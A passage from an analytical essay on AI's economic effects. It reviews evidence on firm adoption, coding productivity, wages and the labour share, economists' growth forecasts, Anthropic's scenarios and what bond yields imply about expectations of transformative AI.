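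The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% said yes, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and firms' plans implied 22% within six months. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share had risen to about 22%. Firms had also predicted their own adoption well in the first half of 2025, according to a 2026 Federal Reserve note. Figures before November 2025 are not comparable, because until then the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Poleg, who charts the series, warns against reading the jump at that point as growth.

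Adoption rose by four percentage points in eight months, a rate of six points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, or sooner if adoption speeds up in the middle, as it often does. But this is a much less demanding measure than electricity's share of factory power, which reached half in 1920, because the census counts a firm as an AI user even if it only uses a chatbot to write advertisements. Among the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

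Counting firms also understates how many people work with AI, because a three-person plumbing business counts as much as a bank. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them were probably using it before their employers had decided whether to adopt it.

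McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 people at companies around the world in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Yet only 37% of all respondents said AI had added anything to operating profit, about the same as the 39% reported the year before (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant, which was also little changed from the year before.

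Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, so most of the gain seems to be lost after firms adopt AI and before they reorganise. The small group with large profits from AI had redesigned their work around it, while most others had added it to existing routines. These findings rest on respondents' opinions, and nearly three quarters of those who used AI in their own jobs were executives or senior managers. Profit is also an imperfect measure of productivity, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition can force them to pass the saving on to customers, and no firm's profit rises.

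### From more code to more software

Software should be the easiest place to find a gain. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI already writes 29% of Python functions in the United States.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that others check before they take effect. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

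AI probably accounts for less than the full doubling. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods estimated average gains of 14% and 18% from adoption. Neither was statistically significant at the usual level, though these methods may understate a gain that grows with use. The company did not assign the tools at random. It also set no limit on AI spending, so most firms should expect smaller gains.

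Much of the delay came from learning. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. Old code also slowed the gains, in roughly the way old factories had slowed electrification. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not clearly different from zero.

Code review then became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and more of those reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring. But the study counts changes to code, so it can't show whether customers got a better product.

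In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of AI coding tools, developers made 180% more commits, which are small recorded changes to a program.

| Measure | Output with AI, relative to without |
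|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

These developers had adopted AI, but reviewing, testing and launching had not kept up, so most of the gain was lost at the reorganisation step. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. The weak-links formula then implies that if writing code had been half the cost of software, making it free would raise output by only 26% (0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26).

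There was a further loss after release. The number of new apps rose in three of the four online marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. People have to adopt new apps too, and these mostly failed to find users, either because they were poor or because customers take time to discover them. The data do not cover software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where AI may have helped more. Teams may also put more improvements into each release, which a count of releases would miss.

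Coding gains from AI may be growing faster than researchers can measure them. METR (2026) had trouble repeating its experiment on how much AI speeds up developers, because many declined to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR therefore thinks its latest estimate of the speedup is too low.

### Revenue and a technology that can install itself

The best evidence against slow adoption is that customers are spending more on AI, since few firms would keep paying more for a product that nobody used. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July 2026.

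Spending can grow much faster than output, however. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, about a twentyfold increase, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. Spending on the tool per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold. Revenue of $100 billion is also only about a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year, it would reach nearly 3% of world output in three years, and it would be hard to argue that adoption was slow.

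AGI might also do much of the work of its own adoption. Firms were slow to use past technologies partly because few people knew how to redesign a factory or an office around them, and AGI would make that expertise widely available. It could read a company's records, interview its staff, write the software that connects old systems and run the new process alongside the old one until managers trusted it. Entrepreneurs could also start firms built around AGI, with no old routines to replace.

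Current AI already helps companies adapt to it a little, which electric motors could not do for factories. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their companies had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end of the study, up from about 19%, partly relieving a review bottleneck that it had helped to create.

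Past delays are therefore a poor guide to how long AGI adoption would take in office work where errors do little harm and no law reserves the task for people. A few years seems more plausible there than the 20-year half-life in Cunningham's deliberately slow case. Past delays remain a better guide to hospitals, courts and power grids, where people would still have to grant approval even if an AGI wrote the application. AGI would also do little to speed up a clinical trial.

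If AI is starting to handle its own adoption, each generation of models should produce gains sooner. The next company to attempt a doubling should reach it in well under ten months, and gains in old code should catch up with those in new code. Releases should rise nearly as fast as commits, and more than 37% of McKinsey's respondents should see an effect on profit. Staffing of customer projects at AI companies would be another sign. OpenAI now sends its own engineers to customers such as John Deere, the tractor maker, to fit its models to their work. If the models could do that job, OpenAI would need fewer such engineers for each dollar of revenue.

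## What growth figures leave out

GDP measures production, so AI could change people's lives a great deal while growth stays close to normal. It could make a useful service almost free, help people stay healthy for longer, or move income from some people to others without changing the total.

### Services that become nearly free

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay. Suppose a household would pay up to $500 for its first legal consultation of the year, $400 for the second, and $300, $200 and $100 for the next three. A lawyer charges $250 a consultation, so the household buys three. Then an AI system offers equally good advice for $5 a consultation, and the household buys all five.

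| | Lawyer at $250 | AI at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 3 | 5 |
| Value to the household | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| Spending | $750 | $25 |
| Consumer surplus | $450 | $1,475 |

The household is $1,025 better off. If it spends the saved $725 on other things, its total spending stays the same, and so does GDP in current dollars.

Real GDP should reflect the gain better, because statisticians adjust for falling prices. If they treat the AI's advice as the same service at a 98% discount, most of the gain will appear as growth. But they may treat it as a new product with no earlier price and record $750 less spending on lawyers, $25 more on AI and $725 more on everything else, which adds up to no growth.

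Even with perfect price data, later improvements would barely raise measured growth, because a product's effect on growth depends on its share of spending. If AI advice accounts for 0.1% of spending, doubling the amount people receive raises measured output by only about 0.1%. Computing power, for example, has risen enormously while computing's share of business income has fallen. But a small share doesn't prove that the hidden benefits are large. The household valued its fifth consultation at only $100 and might not value a sixth at all.

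### Longer and healthier lives

GDP includes what people spend on health care but not how long or how well they live. A cheap pill that prevents heart attacks adds only its price to GDP and can lower GDP if it replaces expensive operations.

Charles Jones has long argued that extra years of life become more valuable as people get richer. He and Robert Hall made the case in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007). Each extra dollar of consumption matters less to someone who already consumes a lot, but an extra year of life is a whole further year in which to enjoy that consumption. A simple version of the argument gives each year of life a value of:

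u = v + ln(c)

Here c is yearly consumption relative to today's, and v is the value of a year of life today, in multiples of yearly consumption. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is about $250,000 a year, or five times a yearly consumption of $50,000, so v is about 5. If consumption doubled, a year of life would be worth 5.7 times the new yearly consumption.

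Suppose a person with 40 years left gains two more healthy years. With a v of 5, the gain is 2 × 5 = 10. Consumption would have to be 28% higher in each of the original 40 years to produce the same gain (e^(10/40) ≈ 1.28). That is more than the 19% rise in output that Jones calculates would follow if cognitive labour became free. With a v of 3, the two extra years would still be worth as much as a 16% rise in consumption.

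This doesn't show that AI will add two years to anyone's life, and new treatments would still have to pass clinical trials. If AI did add those years, GDP per person might fall, because people who spent them in retirement would add to the population but not to output.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and AI becomes able to do the same work for $40,000. If the translator accepts $40,000 to keep the job, the same person produces the same translations. Real GDP and employment don't change, but the translator has lost $20,000 a year to the customers.

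Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where this process could end. He assumes that AGI can do any kind of work, including physical work through machines, if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality, which need not.

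Machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Otherwise the human tasks would be weak links, and growth would stall. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. Workers earn the value of the computing power their work saves, except that people doing supplementary work that only humans still do earn less, because employers would automate their jobs at a higher wage.

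Suppose replacing the workforce would take 100 units of computing power, and the economy already has 100 units in machines. Workers then receive half of all income. If the machines grow to 900 units, output is five times as large and wages are unchanged, so the labour share falls to 10%. As computing power keeps growing, the labour share approaches zero.

Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at between 10^15 and 10^18. The brains of the world's 3.6 billion workers would therefore have 3,600 to 3.6 million times the computing capacity that the economy had in 2023. If the economy's capacity grew 3.75-fold a year, in line with recent trends in hardware and investment, it would match the workforce's after about six to eleven years. But investment probably can't grow that fast for so long, and the calculation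 has no bearing on wages until AGI exists.

In this long run, wages stay constant and the labour share falls only because output rises. Output has to double for the share to halve, which would take 35 years at 2% growth. Restrepo's model therefore doesn't support a forecast in which the labour share collapses after AGI while growth stays normal. Earlier in the transition, however, income could shift without much growth. While people are the only ones who can do an essential task, their scarcity raises their pay. When machines learn the last task that a group of workers can do, that extra pay disappears. The drop is gradual if computing power is scarce, but it can be sudden if firms already have plenty of it and were waiting only for the software.

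Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Any group of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least that much in total. But the proof covers only the total, so workers with particular skills can still earn less. The proof fails if the zone would have to compete with AGI companies for land or energy.

His conclusion that the labour share tends to zero has drawn several objections. Korinek and Suh find that the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a point, because it lets the economy use its abundant capital. Beyond that point it lowers wage growth, and if automation outpaces investment by enough, wages stop growing and the labour share goes to zero.

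*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that perception and movement, which people find easy, can need far more computing power than mathematics. People could therefore keep doing essential physical work, and earning a positive share of income, for a long time. They would do so forever only if computing power stopped growing or no amount of it were enough to automate that work.

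The preference for human service that Clancy described could also keep the labour share above zero. The economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discussed this case on the Dwarkesh Podcast. But people who earn their living by serving one another will also want machine-made goods, so part of their income will keep going to the machines' owners.

### Lower pay before lost jobs

Imas, Koh and Legg argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), an essay from Google DeepMind's new institute, that AI will probably affect wages before employment. Their working paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), illustrates the argument with an economy of 14 people. They describe the results as scenarios, not forecasts.

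Six of the people are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. A firm needs both skills and is limited by its weaker one, so a balanced team is nearly three times as productive per person as a team of coders alone. The other two people are coordinators, who are bad at both tasks but help larger teams work together. In equilibrium, the 14 people form two firms of seven.

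Firms can then run copies of an AI at a cost of 1 each. In this model, "minimal AGI" matches the average person working alone in skill and coordination. "Supercompetent" AI is better than everyone at both tasks but still no better at coordinating.

| | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Minimal AGI | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Supercompetent AI | 0.39 | 0.48 |

With minimal AGI, all 14 people keep their jobs, because teams with complementary skills still outperform teams of identical AI copies. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) describes an experiment that gives this some support. In a test of 100 people in six fields, pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. But specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' by 46%, because the AI firms push the price of output down from 0.3 to about 0.2.

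The loss is smaller than it looks, because the human firms produce as much as before and pay out all their revenue as wages. Their workers' total pay still buys the same amount of what those firms make, but it buys less of anything that AI has not made cheaper, such as housing. Wages can therefore fall here without contradicting Restrepo's result, because he measures total wages in units of output.

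Whether pay falls first depends on what people can earn elsewhere. In the main example, they can earn 0.25 outside these firms, so pay can fall a long way before anyone leaves. Imas and colleagues also try an outside income of 1. In one version, specialists' pay is already at that minimum, so as the AI improves, their employer gradually replaces all of them without cutting pay. In another, all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once when AI becomes good enough at coordinating.

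Minimum wages, unemployment benefits and employers' reluctance to cut pay limit how far wages fall. So the claim is most convincing for well-paid professionals and least so for people near the minimum wage. Where it holds, a stable employment rate is weak evidence that AI is having no effect, as Radio Radio's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports in its account of the essay.

### Data centres and growth in 2025

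Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth in 2025 vary widely. ColoradoBiz reports claims that AI was responsible for 92% or 39% of growth, and estimates as low as zero from economists at large banks. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero", according to Gizmodo. Morningstar, an investment research company, put the contribution at 0.4 percentage points.

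The treatment of imports can explain the difference. When an American company buys a $40,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $40,000. But nobody in the United States produced the server, so statisticians subtract $40,000 of imports and GDP doesn't change. The contribution of AI investment to growth is therefore:

rise in AI investment × (1 − imported share) ÷ GDP

A $200 billion rise in AI investment appears to add 0.67 percentage points to growth in a $30 trillion economy. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* puts the imported share of a data centre's cost at roughly 75%, which would reduce the contribution to 0.17 points. If the imported share were 40%, the contribution would be 0.4 points.

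Goldman's analysts had earlier found a larger effect using a different measure. In September 2025, they estimated that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from the official figures (Fortune, 2025). That is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, still well below the headline claims.

All these figures measure the effect of building AI infrastructure. They show that data centres did not drive American growth in 2025, but they don't show how useful the data centres will be. An imported chip adds nothing to GDP when it arrives, but it can help an American company produce more for years afterwards. That benefit should show up in productivity.

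### Productivity and pay in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth over the whole year was a more ordinary 2.1%. Quarterly figures are unreliable and subject to revision. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave second-quarter growth as 1.4%, and by November the bureau had revised it to 2.1%.

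The longer record is more encouraging. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Output per hour is therefore nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. AI can't explain all of this gain, because ChatGPT came out almost halfway through the period.

Workers have received less of the gain than owners of capital. Hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, about half as much as productivity. The labour share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This series covers a narrower set of employers than the whole-economy measure, which is roughly 60%. The first-quarter share of 53.7% was also a record low at the time (Quartz, 2026). If the share had stayed at that level, total pay in the third quarter would have been about 1.3% higher.

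Restrepo's model predicts a falling labour share after AGI, but the share began falling around 2000, long before modern AI. Average real pay is still rising, so there is no sign yet of a national fall in wages like the one in the 14-person economy. The average could rise even if pay fell sharply in a few occupations.

### Young workers

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from the youngest workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. Other studies find no rise in graduate unemployment.

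Both findings can be true. Suppose a fifth of young workers would normally hold highly exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in those jobs would affect 3.8% of all young workers. If three quarters of them found other work, unemployment in the age group would rise by just under one percentage point, which is easy to miss amid ordinary changes in the economy. Many of those who found other work might earn less, which unemployment figures would not show.

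The 19% gap may also have causes other than AI. Many exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Across the economy, job openings and layoffs changed little in September 2026.

| American evidence | Yardstick | Outside the historical range? |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment added 0 to 0.4 points to growth in 2025 | Growth | No |
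| Productivity rose 2.1% in a year | Growth | No |
| The labour share fell to 53.0% | Division of income | Yes, but only slightly, and the cause is unclear |
| Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers | Employment | Not for total employment |
| Graduate unemployment has not risen | Employment | No |

None of the three measures would count free legal advice or two more years of healthy life. If AI brought both, economists could correctly report no large economic shock, even though most people would consider their lives much better.

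## What economists and financial markets expect

Most economists who study growth and technology expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but expect the American economy to grow at close to its usual rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and half at policy organisations. The researchers paid the respondents, who took eight hours on average.

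Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the 69 economists who took part "leading economists", but only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous names. The 69 were also younger and less cited than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, but this changed the results little.

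Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

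The scenarios described what AI could do, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents had to judge for themselves how widely businesses would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

| Median forecast | Economists, overall | Economists, if rapid | AI experts, overall | AI experts, if rapid |
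|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Yearly TFP growth, late 2040s | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, 2050 (62.6% in 2025) | 58.3% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, 2050 (71.2% in 2023) | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth in the late 2040s is somewhat above business as usual, since the study's two other long-run projections put growth at 1.3% and 1.6% by then. But it is far below Korinek's 18% a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) presents a still faster scenario, based on an essay by Aschenbrenner, in which growth reaches 30% in 2028.

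Economists expect a larger change in how income is divided than in how fast the economy grows. In the rapid scenario, growth would stay within the historical range, but their median forecast has the labour share of income falling from about 55% to 45% by 2050. AI experts expect it to fall to 40%. Karger and colleagues attribute a loss of roughly 10 million jobs to AI in the economists' forecast.

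### Is 3.5% too low?

It seems odd that AI could surpass people at most tasks and add only about a percentage point to growth. The dates partly explain this. The 3.3% is an average for 2025 to 2029, and the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of those years would pass before such AI existed. The forecast for the late 2040s is harder to defend, because businesses would have had such AI for at least 14 years by then.

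Cunningham considers the rapid scenario close to his definition of AGI, and points out that another 20 years of progress would follow it. Yet he calculates that economists expect annual growth to be only 1.5 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year from 2030 would leave output about 34% higher after 20 years. With Cunningham's 20-year half-life for adoption, only half of a rise in potential output in 2030 would show up in actual output by 2050. A single rise in 2030, with no later ones, would therefore have to be about 68% to have the same effect. The weak-links formula gives roughly that gain if tasks that make up 70% of costs become free, σ is 0.3 and displaced workers find no other useful work.

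The economists' forecast could be right, but only if adoption is slow, bottlenecks are severe and there is no further progress after 2030. It also depends heavily on what "most tasks" means. If the free tasks made up 95% of costs instead of 70%, potential output would rise 3.6-fold, and growth would average more than four points above normal even with the same slow adoption. Cunningham defines AGI as doing every task, so he is wrong to treat the two definitions as nearly the same.

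The scenario also requires only that AI cost no more than people, so firms might save little at first. But the savings would soon be large if computing costs kept falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate.

The economists most often justified their expectation of modest growth by arguing that new technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. That is a good reason to expect little effect by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s. In the rapid scenario, they expected AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

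They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Their median forecast in the rapid scenario is that AI will use 7.4% of American electricity in 2030 and 15% in 2050. That is far slower growth than the yearly doubling Cunningham assumes for AGIs. But if chips became just 20% more efficient each year, twice the electricity would run nearly 80 times as many AI workers by 2050. Energy shortages could therefore delay a boom, but probably not by two decades.

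Ageing and lower immigration reduce growth in every scenario, so they can't explain why growth in the rapid scenario is so close to growth in the slow one. If anything, a country short of workers should gain more from machines that can do the work.

Some economists worried about social unrest or catastrophe in the rapid scenario. Cunningham replies that anyone who thinks AI could either boost or wreck the economy should forecast a very wide range of outcomes. But the economists' low-end growth forecast for 2025 to 2029, with a 10% chance of a worse result, was slightly higher in the rapid scenario (1.2% a year) than overall (1.0%). Their high-end forecast for the late 2040s was 7% a year, so they see about a one-in-ten chance of growth well outside the historical range if AI advances rapidly.

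Cunningham is right that these reasons don't justify such a small difference. A more likely explanation is that many respondents did not fully accept the scenario. According to Karger and colleagues, those who departed from its wording mostly assumed slower progress in robotics. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth, which the researchers acknowledge may have pulled the forecasts towards historical rates.

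Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters differ because they disagree about AI, not about economics. Karger and colleagues disagree, based on dividing the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario accounted for 16% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. This is evidence against Cunningham's view, but two people can imagine very different machines when they read "surpasses humans at most tasks", and the method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics.

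### Anthropic's three scenarios

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios use assumptions about AI to calculate growth and other economic results. Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with a no-AI economy that grows by 2% a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
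| Share of that AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
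| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI raises TFP by about 13%. Much of the remaining gain in GDP comes from investment, because high returns lead companies to build up 56% more capital than they otherwise would. If capital were much harder to expand, GDP would be only 21% higher than without AI, and the average wage would be 9% lower rather than 10% higher.

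The 11.5% fall in cognitive wages depends on how readily employers cut pay. If pay adjusted at once, wages in cognitive jobs would be 42% lower and hardly anyone would lose work. If pay adjusted very slowly, wages would be 3% higher, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The main version falls between these cases, with 18% unemployed. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the gain goes to owners of capital.

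AI in the extreme scenario falls well short of AGI. It does less than half of today's cognitive work, robotics does not advance, and faster research adds very little by 2030. A model partly built by Jones, who expects bottlenecks to delay most of AI's benefits, can therefore produce 15% growth without AGI. The result depends on companies adopting AI across 30% of all tasks within about three and a half years, up from the model's starting point of 1.4% in mid-2026.

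These results are closer to the survey than they look, because the 5.4% in the substantial scenario is growth in the final year, while the survey asked for a five-year average. Average growth over 2025 to 2029 is about 3.7% in the substantial scenario and nearly 8% in the extreme one. The 3.7% matches the AI experts' forecast for the survey's rapid scenario.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then put the answers into the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030, which again implies average growth of about 3.7%. When Karger and colleagues asked the public for a growth forecast directly, the median was 2.4%. The surveys took place months apart, and the model may overstate how much AI use raises output, but the gap is consistent with the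 suspicion that people asked for a growth rate stay close to the rates they know.

Anthropic benefits if customers and investors expect AI to have large effects. The paper's estimate of how much work AI already affects comes from records of how people use Claude, and Korinek and colleagues used Claude as a research and writing assistant. They state that the views are their own and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Readers can change the assumptions in an online version of the model. Anthropic's interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the choice of assumptions than the calculations. That interest could bias the assumptions in either direction, since a forecast of mass unemployment among office workers makes regulation more likely.

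### What interest rates should show

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, but bond investors can lose a great deal. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract savings. The simplest version is:

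r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected yearly growth of consumption. ρ measures impatience and includes the yearly risk of extinction. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If g rose to 10%, the real rate would be 11%. If g stayed at 2% but a 2% yearly risk of extinction raised ρ to 3%, the real rate would be 5%.

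Investors who are unsure about AI would demand much less. Suppose that explosive growth of 10% a year would start in five years if it came at all. Over 30 years, consumption growth would then average 8.7%, and the 30-year rate would be 9.7% if investors were certain. Otherwise, they average what the bond is worth to them in each future:

e^(−30r) = p × e^(−30 × 0.097) + (1 − p) × e^(−30 × 0.03)

| Chance of explosive growth (p) | 30-year real rate |
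|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 9.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because the bond keeps nearly all its value if growth stays normal. Even if investors thought the bond would be worthless after transformative AI arrived, a 20% chance of that would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the rate. An ordinary-looking rate can therefore be consistent with a substantial chance of transformative AI.

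Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post. Because 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. But AGI could also arrive soon and have modest effects, so low rates are evidence against an imminent boom or catastrophe, not against imminent AGI. Even if investors were certain of the economists' rapid scenario, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would raise the real rate by only one percentage point with a γ of 1.

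The yield on thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds has since risen, from roughly 1.5% at the start of 2023 to roughly 2.5% in 2025. In the example above, a one-percentage-point rise would match about a 30% chance of explosive growth. Higher central-bank rates and heavy government borrowing could explain the increase just as well.

### Bond yields around new AI models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields should have risen if the releases had led investors to expect faster growth.

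The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users brought forward their forecasts for AGI. They were too large to be likely by chance, and no group of up to three releases accounted for them. Bond traders therefore seem to respond to progress in AI, which counts against the objection that they are uninformed. They could still be wrong about AI's potential, as many expert forecasters have been.

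Under the simple theory, falling yields mean investors became more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with a γ of 2, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. If all 30 changes had been permanent, investors would have cut their growth forecast by about 1.5 points in three years, which is hard to believe. Either the falls in yields later reversed or the simple theory leaves out something important.

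One omission is inequality. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, where households differ, growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, everyone else may expect to become poorer and so save more in safe bonds. In the example above, a household that expects its consumption to fall by 1% a year would accept a real rate of zero (1% − 1%).

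Andrews and Farboodi list other possible causes. Wealthy people may save most of their gains from AI, which would increase the demand for safe bonds. Faster growth would also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They cannot tell which explanation is right. They also cite a study by Björkegren that found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. AI progress alone would not explain that difference.

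Another objection to using bond yields is that traders who expect AGI may have no good way to profit from it. Those who bet on higher rates could wait many years and lose money in the meantime. They would never collect if AI caused extinction, and the winnings would matter less if it made everyone rich. But they could profit before AGI arrived if other investors came to agree with them. If the 30-year yield rose from 3% to 4%, the price of a 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity would fall by about 26%, so an investor who bet against it early could make a large profit within a few years.

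Share prices are even harder to interpret, because they can rise when investors expect higher profits at a few companies but no change in overall economic growth.

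## Effects on security, science and politics without an economic boom

AI could change who can break into a computer network, who makes scientific discoveries and who holds political power even if growth, interest rates and share prices stayed ordinary. Charles Jones's work on weak links is one of the main reasons to expect modest growth. He argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. In his example, a malicious user turns an AI that is superhuman at software engineering against the financial system or a virology laboratory.

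### Breaking one link

Jones and Tonetti's production function shows the asymmetry. Suppose an economy depends on 20 equally important tasks, such as supplying electricity, processing payments and treating the sick. The table gives the change in total output when one task changes and the other 19 stay the same.

| Change to one task | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes unlimited | +5% | +2% |
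| Falls by half | −5% | −8% |
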